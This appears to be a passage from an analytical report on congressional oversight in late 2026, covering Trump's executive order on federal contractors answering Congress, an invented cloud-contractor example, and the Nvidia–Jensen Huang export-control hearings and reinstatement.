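Donors have a stronger argument than contractors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, because it burdened freedom of association more than the state's needs justified. Ballroom donors who asked for anonymity could make a similar argument, since their money went through a nonprofit and some may fear harassment. But the Court has upheld laws that require disclosure of campaign donors, partly because secret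 gifts can hide corruption. A gift to a sitting president's favorite project from a company that needs his approval looks more like the campaign cases. A committee would have a stronger case if it asked about large gifts from companies with business before the government than if it asked for every donor's name.

Garcia told Scharf that Congress gets its authority from the Constitution and does not need the White House's permission, according to Inquisitr's *White House counsel Will Scharf warns some House probes could be criminal* (2026). He also told reporters that his "lawyer up" warning applied to any chief executive who was "ripping off the American people." This made clear that he had been warning businesses as well as officials, but it also gave the administration another hostile remark to cite. James Comer, the Republican who still chairs the Oversight Committee, told the Associated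 Press that Garcia's slogan was in "bad taste," but did not endorse the suggestion of a crime. He called the committee "very independent" and predicted that its members would restrain Garcia if he went too far.

### Executive Order 14438

Trump issued Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), late on Friday, 20 November. The order relies on the Constitution and on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, a 1949 law that lets presidents set purchasing policy. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the aim as protecting the president's privileges from "congressional overreach." In the order, Trump accused some congressional leaders of "harassing private companies that contract with the Federal Government."

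Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the order's terms. The order binds federal contractors and their subcontractors, and requires agencies to make each contractor answerable for its subcontractors. A company that sells nothing to the government could therefore fall under the order if it supplies chips or computing power to a contractor. The order does not appear to bind donors, lobbyists or former employees who have no contract. If a lobbyist received a copy of a contractor's email to the White House, a committee could ask the lobbyist for it.

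Contractors must immediately tell the White House and the agency they work for about any pending or future congressional request concerning their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026) also described this duty. Because the duty covers requests as well as subpoenas, a contractor has to report even a letter of inquiry that it could legally ignore. The duty may already have applied to SpaceX, which has had a Pentagon contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. A week before Trump issued the order, two Democratic senators told Elon Musk to preserve records about that service. By contrast, Jamie Raskin's questions about technology companies' secrecy agreements with local governments mostly concern matters outside the executive branch.

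Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or their agency considers protected by executive privilege. CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) described the same duties to consult and withhold, but mentioned only the White House as deciding what is privileged. If agencies can also decide, the order goes further than the August opinion, which mainly concerned the president and his direct advisers. The order asserts that Congress cannot receive privileged exchanges between government employees and contractors until the executive branch has had a chance to object.

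It is also uncertain whether an agency's instruction counts as a proper claim of privilege. Since Ronald Reagan's 1982 memorandum, administrations have generally required the president's personal approval for a formal claim against Congress. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in Peter Navarro's case lets a president authorize someone else to invoke the privilege, so Trump could argue that the order gave agencies that authority. A judge might accept that argument, or might require Trump or a delegate to examine the particular documents first.

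If a contractor or subcontractor disobeys, agencies must consider canceling its contracts, suspending it or barring it from new ones. Wakeman (2026) wrote in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* that contractors must report requests and withhold what the administration deems privileged "or risk losing their contracts." Agencies only have to consider these penalties, so one that depends on a supplier could decide to keep it. The Pentagon could not easily replace SpaceX's rockets, but it could find other companies to supply ordinary cloud storage.

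The order also requires agencies to coordinate with contractors and the White House when they respond to Congress. Trump's stated reason is that taxpayers lose money when a contractor and the government pursue separate legal strategies over the same request. Agencies must promptly tell contractors about their obligations, and the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, must write guidance on how to comply. The guidance could narrow the order considerably, for example by requiring an agency to identify each document and give a reason before telling a company to withhold it.

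### An invented example: a cloud contractor

Suppose House Oversight subpoenas Larkmere Cloud, an imaginary company that gets $200 million of its $500 million in annual revenue from federal contracts. The subpoena arrives on 2 March 2027 and gives the company until 23 March to deliver its emails with the White House's AI adviser and with the Energy Department. Larkmere's lawyers find five kinds of email and compare them with the August opinion.

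| Email | Does the August opinion cover it? |
|---|---|
| The adviser asks Larkmere's chief executive about an order on data-center permits that Trump is considering, and the executive replies | Probably, if the adviser counts as a "direct adviser" and both kept the exchange confidential |
| The executive asks the adviser to help renew Larkmere's contract with the Energy Department | Probably not, unless the president was going to make that decision |
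| The executive summarizes the first exchange for his finance chief | Possibly, because the summary reflects a conversation with the adviser |
| The executive forwards the first exchange to an outside investor | Probably not, because he disclosed it to someone with no role in advising the president |
| Larkmere and an Energy Department official negotiate the price of cloud storage | No, because the official works for an agency |

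Under the order, these differences matter only if officials choose to recognize them. Larkmere has to report the subpoena at once. On 15 March the White House tells it to withhold all emails with the adviser, including copies and summaries. The Energy Department tells it to withhold the price negotiations, which the department calls part of its own deliberations. That claim is weak, since Larkmere was bargaining for itself and had already seen everything in the emails. But the company would be taking a risk by judging the claim itself.

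If Larkmere gives the committee everything, the Energy Department must consider ending the company's contracts. Federal agencies can cancel most contracts for their own convenience, and officials can quietly decline to renew one. Debarment, a ban on new federal contracts that usually lasts up to three years, is harder to impose. Under procurement rules, agencies can debar a company only to protect the government's interests, not to punish it, and the company can contest the decision. However, an agency can suspend a company immediately while it investigates, and other customers might leave when they hear about the suspension.

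If Larkmere withholds the emails, the committee can reject the claims of privilege and recommend contempt. A sincere belief that the White House was right would be no defense. Larkmere could argue that it relied on an official's assurance that withholding the emails was legal, but courts accept that defense only in narrow circumstances. Its case would be much better if Trump had formally claimed privilege over those emails. The Justice Department would almost certainly decline to prosecute for now, but under the usual five-year statute of limitations, a refusal in March 2027 could be prosecuted until March 2032, more than three years into the next presidential term.

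The Government Executive commentary *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes contractors as choosing between "an existential risk to their business today and contempt proceedings tomorrow." That is only a slight exaggeration for Larkmere, which would lose 40% of its revenue, but a company such as Apple could survive the loss of its federal contracts. Timing matters for all of them. A suspension can come within days, while a House lawsuit can outlast the Congress that filed it, so a company that considered only the next two years would probably obey the White House.

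Larkmere's safest course would be to have a judge consider the dispute before it decides whether to comply fully. It could deliver the undisputed emails, list the rest, and ask the Justice Department to sue to block delivery of those. If a judge barred the company from complying, the committee could hardly blame it for obeying. If the judge refused, the Energy Department would have trouble defending a decision to punish Larkmere. But the Justice Department could decline to sue, and it would benefit from delay. The House could also bring the case itself, though the Senate would be in a stronger position to do so.

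### Objections to the order, and its best defense

On 1 December, the law professor Payvand Ahdout argued in *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (2026) that the order may force contractors to risk contempt by denying Congress information. The risk begins when a committee issues a subpoena, and the president then needs authority to excuse the company from obeying it. An executive order can direct agencies and set terms for companies that want government business, but it cannot repeal the contempt statute. A valid claim of executive privilege could excuse the company, but an instruction to treat a document as privileged could not.

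A company could also challenge Trump's use of the 1949 purchasing law. The law lets presidents set policies that promote economy and efficiency in contracting, and courts have often interpreted it broadly. But several federal appeals courts ruled against President Biden when he used it to require COVID-19 vaccination for contractors' employees, finding that he had gone beyond purchasing into public health. Trump's lawyers would answer that contractors' legal disputes with Congress are a purchasing matter because they cost the government money. That argument may justify coordination, but it is a weak reason to cancel a contract with a supplier that is doing good work, since canceling could easily cost taxpayers more than duplicated legal work would.

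The order could also conflict with whistleblower laws. Federal law bars contractors from punishing employees who give members of Congress evidence of serious waste, illegality or abuse in a federal contract. A company that told its engineers to clear every contact with Congress through the White House could violate that law. The order's effect on individual employees will depend partly on how agencies describe it to companies. Contractors would be wise to tell staff in writing that they can still report wrongdoing.

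A company that volunteered information to Congress might also claim First Amendment protection against losing its contracts. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government generally cannot end a contractor's contract in retaliation for speech on public matters. The government could reply that it was protecting its own confidential information, which is a better reason than dislike of the company's opinions. The company's claim would be strongest for documents it wrote itself that contain nothing secret.

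The best defense of the order is that the privilege would protect little if a contractor could waive it. A court can't undo the disclosure once a committee has read an email, so the president needs to hear about a request before the company answers. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but President Gerald Ford's Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit let the government press its claim even though a private company held the letters. The court gave neither side everything it wanted and twice pushed them to negotiate.

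That case supports the order's notice requirement better than its penalties. Ford's lawyers asked a judge to stop AT&T rather than threatening the company's government contracts, so the court could consider what Congress needed. The letters also contained the government's national security information, while many of the emails Democrats want would show what companies asked for. It would be fairly easy to defend an order that required prompt notice, allowed a short delay and committed the Justice Department to sue over anything it wanted withheld. Trump's order instead lets the administration pressure a company into withholding documents before any judge has looked at them.

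Inquisitr, citing Fox News, reported that the order could face legal challenges, particularly if officials tell contractors to defy a subpoena. A contractor could sue after losing a contract, but few would want to sue an important customer before then. The order's validity may first come up when a committee tries to enforce a subpoena and a company under White House instructions cites the order as its reason for refusing.

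Democrats could also use an appropriations bill to bar agencies from spending money to penalize contractors for answering Congress's requests. Trump could veto the bill to protect the order, but he would risk a partial government shutdown. Republicans might also hesitate to defend the order, since a future Democratic president could use it to keep contractors from answering their requests.

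## Nvidia and Jensen Huang, the first test, November to December 2026

Congress questioned one technology executive with close ties to Trump, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, before Democrats took over. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. In the first three days of December 2026, while Republicans still controlled both chambers, Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered lawmakers' questions about chips that had reached China and about the company's dealings with the Commerce Department. Huang had resigned three weeks earlier and returned to his post on 23 November, after Trump pressed the board to take him back.

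### Export controls and Megaspeed

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a license to export the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older chip, to approved Chinese customers, but the newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) explained that Chinese companies that want restricted chips can try to buy them through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely.

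The main suspicions concern Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed violated export controls. US officials began investigating the company in 2024 and inspected it in person with Singaporean police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia only as a witness, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (2026). An official told Newsweek on 3 December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

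Nvidia's critics in Congress accuse it of paying too little attention to where its chips went. They also want to know whether it used its access to officials to help Megaspeed. According to Stanciuc (2026), the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. The timing does not prove that the lawyer caused the halt, but it gives a committee good reason to ask the department and Nvidia what they discussed.

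Even the date when Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed is uncertain. US authorities say it was June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), but Teter told the House that he ordered a block on sales that October. Both could be right if the last sale came in June and the formal block followed. Nvidia's sales records should settle the question.

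Some of the suspicion falls on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lotz and Pantazi (2026) reported in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* that officials elsewhere in the administration had come to believe he was delaying action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that his department and others had agreed to put Megaspeed on a list of companies that threaten national security, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen."

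### How Huang left and came back

In early November Huang admitted that he had been "unfaithful" to his wife. One relationship was with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about the relationship had reached Lutnick. Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November without giving a reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), and the company announced the change the next day. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and the investor Harvey C. Jones became the board's first chair, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

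Huang offered to return the following week, and the board said it had no plans to reinstate him. Trump then asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board, the Times reported. Vance set out to secure the assurances directors needed that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security and that he was not facing criminal charges (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) summarizes the report). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) also described a weekend of planning by administration officials, who cited economic concerns.

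On Sunday 22 November Trump posted that bringing Huang back would be best for both Nvidia and the country. The next day the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. NBC News reported that Trump had pressured the company. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), quotes Trump telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He would not say whether he had called in to the board's meeting, but said he was "represented" there.

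In a more formal account, Nvidia's board said it was satisfied with Huang's candor and ability to lead, and that input from senior US government officials had convinced it that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors would continue investigating reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The board had also created a committee on national security and export controls, and Nvidia would hire a chief compliance officer.

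The two accounts could both be true, because a board can decide for itself that it wants its founder back and still need the government to rule out the worst explanation of what he did. But the directors had turned Huang down only days before, and the main known change since then was the administration's effort on his behalf. Their emails and minutes from 18 to 23 November would show whether they treated the administration's assurances as information or as an instruction.

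### Demands from both parties

Democrats had planned to investigate favors that companies sought from Trump. In this case, Trump had helped an executive keep his job at a company that had given $25 million for the White House ballroom. No public evidence connects the gift to the reinstatement.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised that Democrats would "wield their full power to investigate any wrongdoing" by the administration, Huang and other Nvidia executives. His House counterpart, Hakeem Jeffries, also promised a wide investigation. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called for answers and sworn testimony. Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee from January, which would give her more power to obtain them.

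Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked about stock trades. Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 33% at the opening bell on 23 November. Just before the official announcement, Trump told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be," according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Anyone who knew the decision before the public did could have made a great deal of money. Stock exchanges were closed for most of the weekend effort to reinstate Huang, so an investigator would look at trades late on Friday and before the market opened on Monday. Gallego's question is not evidence that anyone made such a trade, and brokers' records would answer it better than Nvidia's files.

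Several Republicans also broke with Trump over Huang, including Senator John Curtis of Utah and three House chairmen: Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee, Brian Mast of Foreign Affairs, and John Moolenaar of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Mast and Moolenaar also ran the House interviews. Lotz and Pantazi described the affair as one of the few issues on which congressional Republicans have broadly defied the president.

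Trump replied that Huang was a "Great Patriot and National Treasure." He said that, according to the attorney general, nothing the government had found suggested Huang had broken the law. He also told Nvidia to finish its internal investigation of export compliance. White House spokesman Matthew Middleton told Newsweek that the administration had consistently wanted the most advanced chips to go to American companies, not "Chinese shell companies."

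The attorney general's assurance is awkward for the Justice Department because its Megaspeed investigation, in which Nvidia is a witness, is still open. If prosecutors later found evidence against Huang, they would have to contradict what Trump had told the public. This gives members of Congress a reasonable argument for doing some of the investigating themselves.

### Who testified, and on what terms

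All three sessions lawmakers scheduled for Huang and Teter took place. Lutnick had been due to testify on the same day as Huang, but he was no longer on the Senate's witness list.

| Date | Witness | Setting | Under subpoena? | Under oath? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Jensen Huang | Private House interview | No subpoena announced | Yes |
| 2 December | Tim Teter | Private House interview | No subpoena announced | Not announced |
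| 3 December | Jensen Huang | Public hearing, Senate Banking | No subpoena announced | Yes |
| 17 December (planned) | Howard Lutnick | Public hearing, Senate Banking | Only if he fails to appear | To be seen |

The Associated Press had expected three House committees at Huang's interview. He testified before the chairmen and ranking members of two, Foreign Affairs and the Select Committee on the CCP, according to the select committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Such interviews are often unsworn, so Huang's oath made this one more formal than most, though lying would have been a crime either way.

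### Huang's House interview

Huang answered questions for more than 11 hours. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) complained that he had 27 days to prepare, which suggests the committee first approached him around 4 November, before he resigned. He could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much revenue they brought in, what checks Nvidia had done on the company, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

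By the committee's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The totals alone are limited evidence of evasion, since lawyers tell witnesses not to guess and a long interview produces many questions. The subjects of the questions are more telling. A chief executive might well not know one customer's revenue, but Huang also said he could not recall whether he held an active US security clearance, which seems harder to forget.

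He did shift his position on smuggling. In 2025 he said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He told the committees under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

The committee's Republican majority wrote the summaries, which are harsher than the evidence supports in at least one place. The takeaways from 1 December state that Alice Huang had unmonitored access to Jensen Huang's phone and computer in China at least once. The guide to the transcript, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), says only that she "could have had access." The chairmen deserve some credit for publishing the whole transcript, with redactions, three days after the interview, because readers can now check the claims about it.

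The same guide lists Huang's testimony that he routinely deletes his messages, which may be the most important thing he said for an investigator. Deleting messages is generally legal until someone expects an investigation. If a committee subpoenas Huang in 2027 for his messages with an official, he might have none left to produce, though other people may still have their copies.

### What Teter disclosed about the Commerce Department

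Huang repeatedly told the committees that Teter was responsible for export compliance, checks on customers and contacts with the government. Lawmakers said Huang had told them that Teter was ultimately responsible, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Teter, the next witness, gave a much more detailed account.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter said he learned in 2025, from an email, that Jensen Huang had met Alice Huang, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. He understood that the Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on." By his account, he spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed attorney, and soon afterward told Jeffrey Kessler, the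 under secretary who runs BIS, about a "strange issue." Kessler sent him to the enforcement officials, who replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation.

On this account, Nvidia asked about an investigation of its customer and the officials turned it away. That does not support the claim that the company stopped the inquiry, though Teter has an obvious interest in describing his role as harmless. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility." He also believes that Jensen Huang withheld information from him.

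Teter's account of the H200 is more damaging to the administration. He says that around early 2026 Kessler sent him the draft national security conditions for selling the chip to China. Teter passed the draft to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. They suggested edits, which he combined into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with officials from several US agencies.

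Asking a rule's targets for edits through a company that profits from the sales is much stranger than asking an industry for comments, which regulators often do. An exporter's customers may still know whether a condition is workable. Committee Republicans wrote that "Chinese military companies" had "helped write" the conditions. Teter's account supports a narrower claim, that the companies saw a draft and proposed changes, but it does not establish that BIS accepted any of them.

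Teter also gave the committee reasons to doubt Nvidia's safeguards. He said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia had blocked sales to businesses in Alice Huang's network since November 2026, but it may not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into computers and sell them in Southeast Asia. If it didn't, the block would do little to stop shipments.

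### The Senate hearing

On 3 December Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang testimony live updates* (2026). He spoke more plainly about smuggling than he had in private. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chair, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican. He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after manufacturers had put the chips into systems. He also described software called Fleet Intelligence that helps to locate chips after a sale, but conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it.

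Republicans were as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama accused Huang of arrogance. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. Some lawmakers accused him of lying about chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia said afterward that the testimony had made clear that the company complied with the law and had new safeguards.

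Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. These were the only new facts about the president to come out of the three days. The administration would have had difficulty keeping the calls secret, because the Justice Department's August opinion on private advisers covers only talks about a president's official decisions, and choosing Nvidia's chief executive was the board's decision.

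During the hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, asked for a vote on a subpoena for Lutnick. Political Wire's *Tillis Requests Vote to Subpoena Lutnick in Senate* (2026) carried the first report of the request. Lutnick had promised the day before the hearing to testify on 17 December, after repeated negotiations, threats of a subpoena and help from the White House. The committee approved the subpoena by voice vote with no audible opposition, so Scott can issue it without another vote if Lutnick does not appear. Scott and Warren said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's whole board.

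### What Nvidia's own investigation found

On 4 December, the day after the hearing, Nvidia told investors it could not file its quarterly report on time. It had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts might go unnoticed. It said investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessments of those controls or on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses*, 2026). The company also said that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone" (Dina, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, 2026).

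The investigation started with Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Gerut (2026) reported in *Nvidia is probing its ex-sales chief* that the investigation now also covers Jay Puri, Nvidia's former sales chief, and his relationship with an executive at Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Puri was one of the executives at the 2025 meeting with Megaspeed's lawyer.

The board's statement of 23 November, in which the directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candor, now looks hasty. Ten days later, Huang told Ricketts that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to them and that they had not asked him directly until recently. The next day, the company reported a failure of tone at the top. None of this establishes that Nvidia broke export law or that its published profits are wrong.

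The directors' lawyers can search Nvidia's systems and interview its staff, so they may have learned more in a few weeks than Congress did. Their notes and report would save a committee months of work, but Nvidia would probably claim attorney-client privilege over them. It could still hand over the underlying emails, since a lawyer's review does not make them privileged.

### Whether other executives would come

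Huang appeared twice in three days without a reported subpoena, while a cabinet secretary gave a firm date only after weeks of pressure. That fits the Democrats' expectation that companies will cooperate more readily than officials.

His circumstances were unusual, though. The people asking could already issue subpoenas. His board was still investigating him, and the administration had just vouched for him, so a refusal would have embarrassed everyone who had helped him return. Nvidia also depends on BIS for its export licenses and on Congress for the law that governs them. A ballroom donor that isn't under federal investigation would have less reason to be polite.

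Getting an executive to appear is also easier than getting answers. Huang spent more than 11 hours answering House questions but left many basic ones about Megaspeed unanswered. An executive who appears voluntarily and remembers little is hard to punish, because a committee would have to prove he was lying about what he remembered. Teter was more useful, so a committee in 2027 might do better to start with the lawyers, lobbyists and sales staff who handled the work.

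### What the documents could add

Congress has mostly published testimony so far, so the case only partly tests whether company files reveal dealings with officials. But Teter's account suggests the files exist. Nvidia should have the draft conditions Kessler sent, the edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, the version Teter put together and any notes from the call with the agencies.

A committee that obtained those papers could compare them with the conditions BIS finally issued. If a clause that Alibaba wanted removed was in the draft but not in the final text, the committee would have strong grounds for asking Kessler why. If BIS rejected every edit, the charge that Chinese companies wrote American policy would fail. Nvidia's papers could establish either result, but not why BIS made a change.

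Attorney-client privilege would not protect most of this material. Teter's legal advice to Huang may be privileged, but an email to a regulator or a Chinese customer is not confidential advice to a client. Trump's 20 November order to federal contractors also did not stop Teter from describing his talks with Kessler 12 days later.

### How far Republican support would stretch

Republicans joined this investigation because it concerned China. The two House chairmen want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, which gives their inquiry an obvious legislative purpose. They were willing to embarrass Kessler and Lutnick to get the legislation passed, but they showed much less interest in the president. The 13 items they highlighted in Huang's transcript deal with smuggling, Megaspeed, his security clearance and his relationship with Alice Huang, and none mentions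 Trump, Vance or the reinstatement.

Democrats want to know about those subjects, so the coalition may not last once they choose the questions. In 2027, a subpoena about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed would probably keep Republican votes, but one about the directors' conversations with Vance might lose many of them. The Senate's voice vote on Lutnick is also weak evidence of how individual Republicans would behave, because voice votes don't record how each senator voted, and Tillis, who asked for it, leaves the Senate in January.

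Huang had almost nobody on the committee to defend him, so refusing was riskier for him than it would be for most of the executives Democrats have named. Republicans have mostly defended the administration on the ballroom, Palantir's immigration contracts and DOGE, none of which involves a foreign adversary. A company facing questions about those subjects could expect friendly members at its hearing and a party-line contempt vote. Data centers are the most likely exception, because Republican voters dislike them too.
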